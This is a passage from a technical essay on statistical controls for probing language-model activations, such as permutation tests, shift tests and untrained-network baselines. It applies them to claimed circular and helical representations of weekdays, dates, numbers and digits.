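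Harris recommends session permutation when the experimenter doesn't control the variable. This method pairs the neural data from one session with the behaviour from another. It needs at least five sessions, because five can be paired in 120 ways. A language model study could pair the activations from one document with the labels from another, for instance the position within the current line when lines differ in length. This is useless for position counted from the start of the text, because every document has the same labels (1, 2, 3 and so on).

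For absolute position, the safeguard is simpler, since the probe only has to work, with the same weights, on documents it wasn't trained on. This follows from Harris's definition of a correlation as a relationship that holds across repeats of the experiment. The requirement rules out coincidences peculiar to one text, but not correlations with anything that changes the same way in every text, such as the amount of preceding context.

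### Why shifts and rotations often fail as controls

A linear shift test needs only one session. It compares a central stretch of one series with the simultaneous stretch of the other, then with stretches from slightly earlier and later. Harris's simulations in *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series* (2020) used 19 shifts in each direction, and a result counted as significant only if the association was stronger for the unshifted pair than for all 38 shifted pairs. This rule is deliberately conservative and, according to Harris, has about half the power of an approximate version. The test also assumes one series is stationary, meaning its statistics don't change over time.

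Many researchers instead use a circular shift, which moves the end of the series to the beginning and so discards no data. But the series usually jumps suddenly where the old end meets the old beginning. This jump makes the shifted series predict worse than the real one for a reason unrelated to the hypothesis, so the circular shift produces many more false positives than the linear shift.

Angles have a more basic problem, which is that some relabelings only rotate the circle. If every weekday's label moves forward by one day, the circle turns by 51.4°. Let R be the matrix for that rotation. If P was the best probe for the old labels, RP is the best for the new ones and has exactly the same errors, so the "control" score equals the real score however good the representation is. The same applies to any label that advances at a steady rate. Shifting every position on a line also leaves the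 score unchanged, because it adds a constant that the probe's constant term absorbs.

The spin test applies the same idea to a sphere. Brain researchers use it to compare two maps of the cortex that both vary smoothly from place to place. *Mapping cerebral blood perfusion and its links to multi-scale brain organization* describes a procedure that projects the brain regions onto a sphere, rotates their coordinates at random and gives each region the value of the closest rotated one. Repeating the rotation 1,000 times produces 1,000 maps with the same values and smoothness, but with the values in the wrong places.

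The spin test, which rotates the labels over the sphere, does not work for a probe that outputs positions on a sphere, like the one that Berdnikov and Liokumovich fitted to the stars, because a rotated probe fits the rotated coordinates equally well. The test suits a value that varies over the sphere, such as the average temperature of a city. A probe that reads real temperatures from city names should beat the same probe on a rotated temperature map. If it doesn't, the activations may contain only a rough location, from which a probe can read any smooth map.

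### Smoothness and the seasons

On a line or a circle, random smooth functions of position test whether a probe succeeds only because nearby items have similar activations. One way to make such a function is to add a few slow waves with random heights and starting points. The probe is then trained to predict the function's value at each item's true position. If it reads these functions as well as it reads the real coordinates, then nearby items have similar activations, but the result doesn't single out the proposed shape.

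For a position on a line, the comparison is fair only if the random functions are as smooth as the real label. Random functions can't be that smooth on a circle, because the real labels are the cosine and sine of the angle, which are the slowest waves that fit round it. Every other pair of equally slow waves is a rotated, reflected or stretched copy of them. Control functions with faster waves are rougher and so usually harder for a probe to learn, which gives the real labels an advantage that no choice of random function removes. It is better to report a separate score for each number of waves round the circle.

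In *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension*, Jia (2026) applied a related check to the inputs instead of the labels. Jia predicted brain recordings from language model activations and compared the activations with several controls, including random features that drifted at a matching rate, circular shifts, and shuffled blocks of the story. To pass, the real activations had to beat the strongest available control, which is stricter than beating the average. In two of the datasets, 67 of 432 combinations of model, dataset, layer and metric passed.

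No random labelling can deal with a confounder that is itself a good clock. In a northern city, the length of the day follows roughly a cosine over the year that peaks in late June. Temperature follows another that peaks about a month later. Two such waves with different peaks determine both cos θ and sin θ:

cos(θ − α) = cos α cos θ + sin α sin θ

cos(θ − β) = cos β cos θ + sin β sin θ

These two equations with two unknowns can be solved unless the peaks coincide or are half a year apart. A circular probe would therefore recover the day of the year from a network that represented only temperature and daylight, and every permutation of the months would do worse. Harris points out that neither pseudosessions nor session permutation can separate a variable from a confounder that depends on it. A better experiment changes the relationship between the date and the seasons by using a city in the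 southern hemisphere, where the seasons are shifted by half a year. If a probe trained on prompts about Oslo was reading the seasons, it would be about 180° off on prompts about Sydney.

### Selectivity for angles

For a circular probe, a convenient score is the average cosine of the error over the test tokens:

A = average of cos(θ̂ − θ)

A perfect probe scores 1, random guesses average 0, and a probe that always points the wrong way scores −1. The cosine needs no special rule for going the short way round, and a higher score is better, so the usual subtraction works. With control scores A₁ to Aₘ from m different labellings,

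selectivity = A_real − (A₁ + … + Aₘ) / m

This difference needs a measure of how easily it could arise by luck. If b of the m control labellings score at least as high as the real one, the permutation p-value is

p = (1 + b) / (1 + m)

Adding one to both counts includes the real labelling among the possibilities, so p can never be zero. Suppose a probe scores 0.90 on the calendar order and averages 0.70 on the 359 other circular orders, and it scores 0.90 or more on 12 of them. Selectivity is then 0.20, and p is (12 + 1)/(359 + 1) = 13/360, or 0.036.

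The number of labellings limits how small p can get. *Integrating brainstem and cortical functional architectures* used the same formula with 10,000 rotations, so its smallest possible p was 0.0001. Five types have only 12 circular orders, so a probe for them can't reach 0.05 even if the real order ranks first. Six types have 60 orders, which is enough. A permutation test of this kind isn't worth running for the four seasons, which have only three orders.

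Each control labelling should go through the same fitting procedure as the real labels, including the choice of layer and the number of principal components. Otherwise the search over these settings favours the real labels. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) shows how much the fitting procedure alone can contribute. The study looked for a direction in a model's activations that carried a misleading hint about a question's answer, then measured the effect of changing the activations along that direction. In the strongest case, the effect exceeded that of a random direction with matched geometry in all three runs, but a direction fitted by the same procedure to scrambled labels reproduced 61 to 76 per cent of the effect.

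Selectivity will also be close to zero, whether or not the days form a circle in the activations, if the probe has enough dimensions to fit every order and has seen all seven days in training. Holding out whole days avoids this problem, and the scores of the control orders then give the no-structure baseline for those activations.

### Rotations, mirror images and skipped days

Of the 5,040 ways to permute seven labels, 14 only rotate or reflect the circle. A linear probe fits all 14 equally well, for the reason given above for shifts, so they are equivalent to the real labels and should be excluded from the controls. A random permutation is one of these 14 only once in 360 draws on average, so including them does little harm for weekdays. With four types, however, a third of all permutations only rotate or reflect the circle.

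Two other weekday orders need separate treatment. If the distance between two days' mean activations depends only on how many days apart they are, the seven means spread over three perpendicular planes. In the first plane, the days go round in calendar order. In the second, each day's angle is doubled, which puts days three apart next to each other (Monday, Thursday, Sunday). In the third, the angle is tripled, which puts days two apart next to each other. The doubled and tripled patterns are called higher harmonics, and they appear whenever the days lie on a closed curve more complicated than a flat circle.

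Call the radii of the circles in the three planes r₁, r₂ and r₃, with wₕ = 1/rₕ². Fitting six days by least squares with the smallest possible weights, as in the earlier held-out examples, gives

output for the missing day = target × [1 − 3.5 × wₕ / (w₁ + w₂ + w₃)]

where h is 1 for the calendar order, 2 for steps of three and 3 for steps of two. Equal radii give −1/6, the no-structure result. With radii of 4, 2 and 1, the factors are 5/6, 1/3 and −5/3. The calendar order gets a held-out error of 0°, and so does the order by steps of three.

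Yet this representation respects the calendar, with neighbouring days closest together and days three apart farthest. A perfect score of 1 for the order "Monday, Thursday, Sunday" doesn't show that the probe can fit anything. An order comes out right only if its share of w₁ + w₂ + w₃ is below 2/7. Three shares that small would add up to less than 1, so at least one of the three orders always fails.

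It makes sense to report the three orders separately and calculate selectivity from the other 357. For months, only the order in steps of five (January, June, November and so on) needs separate reporting, because multiplying the angle by 2, 3, 4 or 6 puts different months in the same place.

### Does a control task measure the right thing?

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) object that the best possible solution to a control task is a lookup table with no learned parameters. The table returns the label a word had in training, or the most common label if the word is new. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore means choosing probes that are bad at memorising. The researchers see no reason to penalise memorisation, since it is part of knowing a language. They would use the most accurate probe available, because they think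 probing should estimate how much information the activations carry about a property, and a better probe gives a tighter estimate.

In place of control tasks they propose control functions. A control function removes something from the activation, for instance by replacing it with a fixed vector for the word, which discards the context. The gain is the information lost:

gain = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R))

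Here T is the property, R the activation, c the control function and I the mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For part-of-speech tagging, activations from BERT, a 2018 language model, gave a higher estimate than fixed fastText word vectors in only five of 11 languages, and by less than 9 per cent. These small gains suggest that knowing the word is nearly enough for this task.

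For a weekday circle, the gain is zero by definition, because the word "Monday" already determines the angle 0°. A network that arranges the weekdays in a perfect circle and one that represents them as seven unordered points carry the same information about the angle. Mutual information doesn't change when the points move, as long as they stay distinct, so it can't test a claim about a circle, which is entirely about where the points are. Control functions are more useful when the context determines the answer, as in "very early on Monday" or position in a text.

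The point about lookup tables is harder to dismiss, because for the days of the week a lookup table is the best solution to both the control task and the real task. In part-of-speech tagging it is the best solution only to the control task, since a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. A control task on days seen in training can therefore reveal a probe's spare capacity, but only held-out days can distinguish a probe that reads a circle from one that has memorized a list. Pimentel and colleagues also accept that simple probes may reveal how information is structured, and they call for a rigorous definition of "ease of extraction". Extraction by a linear map with a stated number of dimensions is one such definition, though a narrow one.

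In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested three probes on the language model GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. One of them, the prompting probe, learns vectors to place before the text, and the model itself then produces the label. The control task gave each word a random part of speech.

| Probe | Control accuracy, trained (%) | Control accuracy, random (%) | Selectivity, trained | Selectivity, random |
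|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 74.5 | 7.7 | 19.8 | 5.5 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 69.6 | 45.7 | 24.4 | 2.2 |
| Logistic regression | 48.8 | 35.8 | 40.8 | 3.1 |

Control accuracy was lower on the random network than on the trained one for all three probes. The prompting probe looks the least selective of the three on the trained network, yet it learned almost nothing from the random one. If control accuracy measured only the probe, it would be the same on both networks. Li and colleagues conclude that it depends on the representation as well as the probe.

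In Hewitt and Liang's figures for ELMo, control accuracy was higher on the untrained network than on the trained one, probably because the untrained network kept its word embeddings, whereas Li and colleagues reset all of GPT-2. A control score therefore measures how easily a particular probe can recover word identity from particular activations. It is still the right comparison for the real score on those activations, but because it varies with the activations, selectivity is a poor basis for ranking two networks or two layers unless the real and control scores are reported with it.

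### A separate control for each claim

Some recent studies choose their controls to suit the claim they are testing. Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, studied models that had to notice when the rules of a game had changed. They sorted activations into eight conditions and measured how well a linear classifier separated two groups of four, using shuffled labels as the control. They also measured whether a classifier trained on some conditions worked on the rest, and whether the differences between conditions pointed in parallel directions. Shuffled labels would have been too weak a control for these last two measurements, because shuffling destroys the separation between groups as well as any parallel structure.

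For both, they scrambled the order of the activation's dimensions, with a different scrambling for each condition. Each condition keeps its own cluster of activations, but the clusters no longer share directions. Applied to the days of the week, this would leave seven means roughly equidistant if they started with similar lengths, giving a no-structure case built from real activations. Beating this baseline would show that the days have some common geometry, but that might be a weekend cluster rather than a circle, so the type permutation would still be necessary.

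In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) matched their controls to the properties of words. They trained probes to recognise 35 categories, such as animal nouns, from the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary and turns a model's last activation into a score for each possible next token. Animal nouns might also have similar lengths or frequencies, so one control replaced each category with random tokens matched on these and other properties, and another shuffled labels only among matched tokens. A third probe was trained only on these properties. In Pythia-160M, the probes for 33 of the 35 categories scored above the 95th percentile of both random controls by training step 512, and all 35 did by step 1,000. However, with 20 random draws per control, the smallest possible p-value was 1/21, or 0.048.

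Seven weekdays are too few to match in this way, but a probe on the words' superficial properties is easy to run. The English names have 6, 7, 9, 8, 6, 8 and 6 letters from Monday to Sunday. A linear fit from these lengths to the points on the circle has an R² of 0.20, compared with an average of 0.17 over all 360 orders, so length gives the calendar order little advantage. Word frequency would need the same check.

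He and colleagues also found that their original split put related words in both the training and test sets. For 37 per cent of the test tokens that belonged to a category, a variant such as "Dog" for "dog" was in the training set. When they kept variants together, the median accuracy at the end of training fell from 0.874 to 0.841, and one category dropped to chance throughout. A probe for weekdays has the same weakness. To hold out Monday properly, a researcher also has to remove "monday" and "Mon" from training.

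## Which circles and helices have been tested against shuffled labels?

Researchers have run label controls on circles of dates, times of day and decimal digits, and on a helix of numbers. Most of the results beat their controls, but few of the controls were as strict as permuting whole types. Engels and colleagues supported their claim of a weekday circle mainly with interventions and plots made without labels.

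### Supervised multi-dimensional scaling

*Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* has the largest of these sets of controls, covering eight tasks about time in three small language models. In the date task, a prompt describes three people who did the same thing on different dates and ends with words such as "The first person that took a bus was". The researchers recorded the activation at the last token and labelled it with the correct person's date. They converted each date to a number y, from 0 for 1 January to 1 for 31 December.

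The method, SMDS for short, starts from the user's rule for the distance between labels. For a circle of radius 1, the rule is the straight-line distance between two points on the circle:

d = 2 sin(π × min(δ, 1 − δ)), where δ = |yᵢ − yⱼ|

Under this rule, dates a quarter of a year apart have a distance of 1.41, and dates half a year apart have a distance of 2.

Classical multidimensional scaling then turns the distances into points. If D is the matrix of squared distances and H is the matrix that subtracts the average from a column of numbers, then −½HDH contains the dot product of every pair of centred points. Its leading eigenvectors, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue, are the points' coordinates. SMDS keeps the first three coordinates. With the circular rule, the first two trace a circle and the third is zero.

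Ridge regression then fits a linear map W from the activations to these ideal points, with a penalty of 0.1 on large weights. For a circle, this is the circular probe with a penalty. Because the procedure starts from distances, it also works for semicircles, logarithmic lines, separate clusters and any other shape with a distance rule.

The last step scores the map on activations that were not in the fit. The score, called stress, compares the distances between outputs with the ideal distances:

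S = Σ (‖Wxᵢ − Wxⱼ‖ − dᵢⱼ)² / Σ dᵢⱼ²

A perfect map has a stress S of 0, and a map that sends every activation to the same point has a stress of 1. The paper reports −log S, so higher values mean a better map.

### Dates pass, and times of day barely do

As a control, the researchers shuffled the labels and repeated the fit with five-fold cross-validation, but only for the shape that had scored best on the real labels. The table shows −log S for two of the tasks. Each real-label score is the shuffled score plus the reported drop.

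| Task and shape | Model | Real labels | Shuffled labels | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates, circle | Llama-3.2-3B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Dates, circle | Qwen2.5-3B | 2.93 | 0.86 | 2.08 |
| Dates, circle | Gemma-2-2B | 2.37 | 0.81 | 1.56 |
| Time of day, circle | Llama-3.2-3B | 1.21 | 0.99 | 0.22 |
| Time of day, circle | Qwen2.5-3B | 1.04 | 0.98 | 0.07 |
| Time of day, semicircle | Gemma-2-2B | 1.15 | 0.68 | 0.47 |

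Results for dates are clearly better than their control in all three models, but for times of day the circle has almost no advantage over shuffled labels. The researchers found no well-organised shape for times of day at the prompt's last token, although a clear circle appeared earlier, at the time expression. They suggest that the two times in each prompt interfere with each other, or that the last token doesn't hold the relevant time.

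The shuffle moved labels between activations, so it is a weak control that a lookup table from dates to positions can beat. The experiment used at most 500 activations per task. If the dates are spread evenly over the year, about two thirds of the test activations have a date that also occurs in training, so the probe could have memorised its position. Permuting the labels by date, so that all activations with the same date get the same new label, would have been a stricter control.

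The paper also reports a control on a flat surface that combines an event's starting date with its duration. The real labels scored between 2.17 and 2.60, and the shuffled ones between 0.47 and 0.52. The p-value was 0.031 (1/32) in all three models. This is the smallest value that a one-sided test on five pairs of scores can give, so it would have been the same if the real labels had scored only slightly higher in every pair.

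### What stress does chance give?

A −log S of 0 is the score of a map whose outputs all coincide, not the chance level. Compared with 0, a circle of times that scores 1.04 looks like a modest success, but a short calculation (new here) shows that 0 is the wrong comparison.

Suppose a probe's outputs lie on a circle of radius 1 but have nothing to do with the labels. Two random points on such a circle are 4/π, or 1.27, apart on average, and their mean squared distance is 2. The output distance d′ and the ideal distance d are independent, so

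S = mean of (d′ − d)² / mean of d² = (2 + 2 − 2 × 16/π²) / 2 = 2 − 16/π² ≈ 0.379

and −log S is about 0.97. Meaningless outputs get this much credit because all distances on a circle lie between 0 and 2, and two random ones are often similar. The five shuffled scores for circles in the table range from 0.81 to 1.00, close to this level. Qwen's 1.04 for times of day is within reach of chance as well. If the meaningless outputs shrink to 81 per cent of the full radius, their score rises to 1.07.

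By the same reasoning, the chance level of S for any shape is 2 − 2 × (mean distance)² / (mean squared distance). The next table gives the chance level for labels spread evenly over four shapes.

| Shape | Chance level of S | Chance level of −log S | Shuffled scores in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.24 to 0.52 (logarithmic lines) |
| Semicircle | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.48 to 0.74 |
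| Circle | 0.38 | 0.97 | 0.81 to 1.00 |
| Sphere | 0.22 | 1.50 | None |

### Which shape wins?

These differences matter because SMDS chooses between shapes by comparing their scores, which are often close. For dates in Llama-3.2-3B, the circle averaged 2.27. A variant that measures distance along the circle's edge got 2.21, a semicircle 2.15 and a straight line 1.85.

Ten-fold cross-validation, repeated five times, could not separate the best shape from the next two or three for most tasks. The researchers then resampled the data 500 times and found a statistically clear winner for every task but one. But the standard errors of about 0.005 measure only how precisely the researchers know the average over the resamples, and they shrink as the number of resamples grows. Multiplying them by √500 gives a standard deviation of about 0.1 across individual resamples, which is larger than the gap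 of 0.06 between the top two shapes. A new set of prompts could easily reverse the order of those two shapes unless their scores rise and fall together.

The exception was a task with only two labels, whether a date falls in a warm or a cold month. Six of the seven shapes got the same score (6.31 in Llama-3.2-3B) because two clusters fit almost any shape perfectly, so a high score with two labels is no evidence for a shape. The circle scored 0 because its rule puts the labels 0 and 1 at the same point.

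Even a reliable ranking would favour shapes with a high chance level. For times of day in Llama-3.2-3B, the raw scores are 0.72 for the line, 0.96 for the semicircle and 1.21 for the circle. Subtracting the chance levels leaves 0.31, 0.38 and 0.24, which moves the circle from first to last. For dates, the subtraction gives 1.45, 1.57 and 1.30, which again puts the semicircle first. The top-ranked shape therefore depends on an adjustment that the paper did not make. Shuffled scores for every shape, instead of only the best one, would supply it. Subtraction is only one rough way to put the shapes on the same scale, and real labels are never perfectly even, so these results don't show that the dates lie on a semicircle.

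The same caution applies to the paper's result for cities. The paper compared several maps of the Earth and found that a sphere fitted best in all three models. The sphere scored between 2.14 and 2.29, which put it 0.16 to 0.18 ahead of a rule based on distances along the Earth's surface. However, the sphere has the highest chance level of the four shapes in the table above, and the paper has no shuffled control for cities.

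### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark controlled the order of the labels more directly. They studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. They reduced the activations at the first number, a, to 100 principal components, then used linear regression to predict these components from nine helix functions (a itself, and a cosine and sine for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100). They chose the periods partly from spikes in a Fourier analysis of the activations and partly because people write numbers in base 10.

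To test the fit, they ran the model on a sum such as 37 + 45, and then on a sum with a different first number. In the second run, they replaced the activation at the first number with the helix's prediction for 37. They measured how much this raised the model's score for the answer to the original sum, and averaged the increase over 100 pairs of prompts. The table gives the largest effect at any layer of GPT-J, as a percentage of the largest effect from inserting the real activation. The first column uses the nine leading principal components of the real activation, to match the helix's nine functions. The "circles" column leaves out the linear term, and the polynomial uses powers of a up to the ninth.

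| Task | Principal components (%) | Helix (%) | Circles (%) | Polynomial (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 74 | 86 | 82 | 37 |
| a − 23 | 83 | 95 | 88 | 39 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 96 | 83 | 78 | 83 |
| a × 1.5 | 85 | 66 | 62 | 62 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 71 | 68 | 65 | 44 |

For addition, the helix keeps more of what the model needs than the principal components do, and far more than a polynomial of the same size. On the last three tasks the principal components do better, and Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the activations probably have further structure that the helix misses. The linear term that turns the circles into a helix adds less than 5 percentage points for addition, partly because the cosine and sine of the period-100 circle already explain 61 per cent of a straight line's variance over the numbers 0 to 99.

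The researchers ran two controls for overfitting. In one, they fitted the helix to 80 per cent of the numbers and patched in its predictions for the other 20 per cent, and the helix outperformed the principal components. In the other, they assigned the numbers to positions on the helix in random order, and the resulting helix had no causal effect. They conclude that nine functions of this kind are not flexible enough to fit arbitrary data.

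### Why the randomised helix fails

This result is largely due to the fit predicting activations from labels, rather than labels from activations. The model processes text from left to right, so the activation at the first number can't depend on the second. Each layer therefore has only 100 distinct activations at that position, one for each number. A probe using all 100 principal components could place them in any order without error.

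The reverse fit has no such freedom. On whole numbers, the sine with period 2 is always zero, which leaves eight useful functions. Averaged over all possible orders of the numbers, the share of activation variance that eight functions predict (the reverse R²) is exactly 8/99, or about 0.08, whatever the activations are and however many dimensions they have. A prediction that keeps 8 per cent of the variance is unlikely to preserve a number well enough for the model to add it correctly.

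Plots of the helix need more care because they use the inverted map, which reads positions from activations and can show a circle that isn't there. If the 100 activations were all the same distance apart, an inverted helix would place every number exactly where its label belongs, even if the labels were shuffled. The neat circles in such a plot are therefore weaker evidence than the failure of the randomised helix in the patching test.

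### A lookup table for digits

Randomising the order of all 100 numbers also destroys the similarity between numbers that share a digit, which is a much simpler structure than a helix. Suppose a network represents each two-digit number as the sum of a code for its tens digit and a code for its units digit, and the ten codes for each place are all equally far apart. The codes then have no order and form no circle. If both places account for the same amount of variance, the helix in its correct order still has a reverse R² of 0.44, more than five times the average for a random order.

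The helix's waves with periods 2, 5 and 10 depend only on the units digit. They give five independent functions, and nine are enough to describe any arrangement of the ten digits. The helix therefore captures 5/9 of the variance between the units digits even if these have no order. Similarly, the remaining functions capture about a third of the variance between the tens digits.

Holding out 20 per cent of the numbers doesn't rule out such a code. When 47 is missing from the fit, 42 and 87 still supply its two digits. A further test by Kantamneni and Tegmark doesn't rule it out either. They fitted a helix with a single period of 100 to all numbers that don't end in 3, then projected 3, 13, 23 and so on to 93. Each landed roughly where it should, with 93 between 89 and 95. If the numbers had nothing in common, all ten would land near the middle, so the test shows some structure. But 93 shares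 its tens digit with nine numbers in the fit, and a code for that digit alone would also place it among the nineties.

Two changes would make the controls stricter. The first is to permute the ten units digits but not the tens digits, which keeps the digit codes and breaks only their order. An unordered code would predict the activations equally well before and after the permutation. The second is to hold out a whole decade, such as 40 to 49, and check whether it falls between the thirties and the fifties.

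### Digits in rival bases

If networks represent digits separately, a probe should be able to read them. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, trained one circular probe for each digit of the numbers up to 2,000, using 1,800 numbers for training and the other 200 for testing. They then trained new probes on the same activations, using the numbers' digits in other bases as labels. The scores below are the share of test numbers for which the probes got every digit right, averaged over all layers from the third onwards.

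| Base | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| 7 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| 14 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 2,000 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

No other small base scored above 0.16. Levy and Geva treat the other bases as a natural baseline. The comparison rules out one explanation, that the probes could extract any labelling of the numbers, because base 7 would then have worked as well as base 10.

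The bases differ in difficulty, however. A number up to 2,000 has eleven digits in base 2, four in base 10 and three in base 14. If errors in different digits were independent, getting all eleven binary digits right 16 per cent of the time would require 85 per cent accuracy on each digit. By the same calculation, the score for base 10 corresponds to 98 per cent accuracy on each digit, and the score for base 14 to 39 per cent. Larger bases also require more precision, because each digit value has 36° of the circle in base 10 but only 0.18° in base 2,000. A probe with a typical error of 2° would look almost perfect in base 10 and useless in base 2,000. The zero for base 2,000 therefore shows that the probe can't read a number exactly, but not whether it can read one approximately.

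Base 5 does well partly because the last decimal digit determines the last base-5 digit. A number that ends in 2 or 7 always ends in 2 in base 5. The next base-5 digit is harder because it depends on the tens and the units together. For example, 42 is 132 in base 5 and 47 is 142. A linear probe can't reliably read that digit from separate codes for the decimal digits, so the score of 0.67 suggests that the activations also contain combinations of digits.

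Changing the base does not test the order of the digits around the circle. Ten digits can be ordered around a circle in 181,440 ways, and nine dimensions are usually enough for a linear probe to fit any of them. The test numbers were new, but each units digit occurs in about 180 of the 1,800 training numbers, so a probe could memorise ten positions and reuse them. For this probe, the types are the digits, so holding out a type would mean removing a digit such as 7 from the units place of every training number.

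Levy and Geva's better evidence for order is a plot. They averaged Llama's activations over all numbers with the same tens digit and projected the ten averages onto their top two principal components, which showed a circular pattern. The averaging used the digit labels but not their order. An open arc would also put the digits in the right order, so the distance between 9 and 0 is needed to distinguish it from a closed circle.

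They also tried the probes, without retraining, on numbers written as words, from "zero" to "fifty". Accuracy peaked at 68.6 per cent at layer 14. The probes therefore read something more general than the appearance of numerals, though this could still be an unordered code for each digit.

Finally, the researchers changed the activations. Reversing the probe's two components should move a digit to the opposite side of the circle, turning 375 into 325, for example. In Llama, this produced exactly the intended number in 10 to 15 per cent of cases, compared with 0.1 per cent for a random replacement. But a code with no circular order would also shift towards the intended digit. The researchers multiplied the reversed components by 19, a factor they had tuned. In a toy case with ten perpendicular digit codes, each of strength 1, this changes the original digit's strength to −3, the strength of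 the digit the probe placed opposite to 4, and the strength of that digit's two neighbours to 3.2. The result is the same whichever digit order the probe was trained on. Repeating the intervention with permuted digits would show how much of the effect depends on the real order.

### A line and a circle do not make a helix

A line probe and a circular probe can both beat shuffled labels when the activations contain only a line or only a circle, so passing both tests is not enough to show a helix. For example, a model's place in a round of conversation can be numbered evenly from 0 at the start of the user's message to 1 at the end of the reply. If the activations contain only a perfect circle, a line probe reaches an R² of 0.61, for the same reason that the period-100 circle explains 61 per cent of a line. If they contain only a line, a circular probe reaches 0.61 for the sine and 0 for the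 cosine. Scrambling the activations across tokens would reduce all of these scores to about zero. Evidence for a helix therefore requires a line probe that scores clearly above 0.61 and a circular probe that recovers both the sine and the cosine.

*The Progress Helix Tracks Reasoning Depth in Language Models* (2026) tests a helix with interventions. Rescaling the speed at which activations move along the curve changed the length of the model's output, and reasoning was most accurate at 0.85 times the normal speed. Replacing the natural curve with a synthetic helix of constant speed made the reasoning collapse. The paper attributes the collapse to the same directions also encoding numbers. If so, the helix describes only part of what those directions encode, and a good fit to the helix would not reveal the rest.

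The last table lists the claims that had some form of label control or rival shape.

| Claim | Control | Result | Not controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates lie on a circle | Labels shuffled across activations | −log S fell by 0.93 to 2.08 | Memorised dates, similarity within seasons, the chance levels of rival shapes |
| Times of day lie on a circle at the last token | Labels shuffled across activations | −log S fell by 0.22 and 0.07 | The same, though there is little success to explain |
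| Starting dates and durations form a surface | Labels shuffled across activations | 2.17 to 2.60, against 0.47 to 0.52 | Memorised dates and durations |
| Cities lie on a sphere | Rival shapes | The sphere led by 0.16 to 0.18 | Shuffled labels, the chance levels of the shapes |
| Numbers from 0 to 99 lie on a helix | Random order of the numbers, and 20 per cent of numbers held out | The random helix had no causal effect, and the real one beat principal components on unseen numbers | Unordered codes for separate digits |
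| Decimal digits lie on circles | The same numbers in other bases | 0.91 and 0.92, against 0.16 or less in every base except 5 | The order of the digits, unseen digits, differences in difficulty between bases |

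## Can the same circle be read from an untrained network or from simple statistics?

Label controls measure how well the probe can fit arbitrary labels by changing what it has to predict from the same network. The untrained-network baseline keeps the real labels and replaces the network with a randomly weighted copy, to measure what training added.

A control task with scrambled angles and a comparison with an untrained network can lead to different conclusions. Suppose a network sees pictures of a clock with one hand. The pictures for 40° and 41° share almost all their pixels, so even a random network gives them similar activations. A circular probe would read the angle well, including angles left out of its training, and it would fail on scrambled angles, so it would pass the control task. The activations do contain a circle, but it comes from the pixels, and of the two tests only the comparison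 with an untrained network would show this.

An untrained language model gives the words "Monday" and "Tuesday" unrelated random vectors, so there is no order of the days for a probe to find.

| What the activations contain | Real against scrambled labels, with whole types held out | Trained against untrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Seven unordered days | Same score | Same score |
| A circle already in the input, such as a clock hand | Real labels score higher | Same score |
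| A circle that training produced | Real labels score higher | Trained network scores higher |

### A date probe that works before training

Fadnavis and colleagues fitted a circular probe for the day of the year to Pythia 1.4B, a language model with public checkpoints from throughout its training. At step 0, when all the weights were still random, the probe already had an R² of 0.956.

| Training step | Probe R² | Circularness |
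|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.956 | 0.002 |
| 128 | 0.960 | 0.003 |
| 512 | 0.983 | 0.006 |
| 1,000 | 0.995 | 0.021 |
| 50,000 | 0.998 | 0.070 |
| 143,000 | 0.998 | 0.063 |

The last column, circularness, is measured without a probe. The researchers computed the cosine similarity between the mean activations for every two days of the year, then averaged it over all pairs the same number of days apart. Circularness is the share of the resulting profile's power at one cycle per year. It grew more than thirtyfold during training, and its final value is about five times the average for phase-scrambled profiles (0.012). The paper concludes that the probe's score reflects "dimensional capacity" and is little evidence of what the network learned. This fits the paper's main finding that a network may not use a direction that a probe can read.

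The supplement describes the probe in most detail for another model, Gemma 2 2B. The researchers fitted it to 3,650 prompts (365 dates in ten templates each) and tested it with five-fold cross-validation, holding out a fifth of the prompts at a time. They balanced the splits by month to prevent seasonal leakage, but balancing also puts every month in both the training and the test data. Almost every test date will also appear in training, in a different template.

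### What a probe gets from the month alone

How can a random network score 0.956? The following calculation is new here and is not the paper's own explanation.

An untrained language model assigns each token an arbitrary vector and mixes these vectors as they pass through its layers. The word "March" therefore leaves a similar trace in every prompt that contains it. Suppose the activations identify the month in this way and contain nothing else about the date. The best prediction for any day in March is then the average of the targets for March, which cover an arc of about 30° on a circle of radius 1. The average of such an arc lies sin 15° / 0.2618 = 0.989 from the centre, where 0.2618 is 15° in radians. The targets have a total variance of 1, and the predictions account for the square of that distance:

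R² = (sin 15° / 0.2618)² ≈ 0.977

A probe that can identify only the month is off by 7.6 days on average and scores higher than the probe on the untrained network.

This result does not depend on the order of the months. If March and August swap places, each still covers an arc of the same length, and its average is still the same distance from the centre. A random order of months also gives 0.977, so this probe's selectivity against permuted months is zero.

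A probe can get a high R² on a circle even when it locates points only roughly. The table gives the R² of a probe that can only tell which of several equal parts of the year a date falls in, again with the parts in any order.

| Parts of the year | R² |
|---|---|
| 2 halves | 0.41 |
| 4 quarters | 0.81 |
| 12 months | 0.977 |
| 52 weeks | 0.999 |

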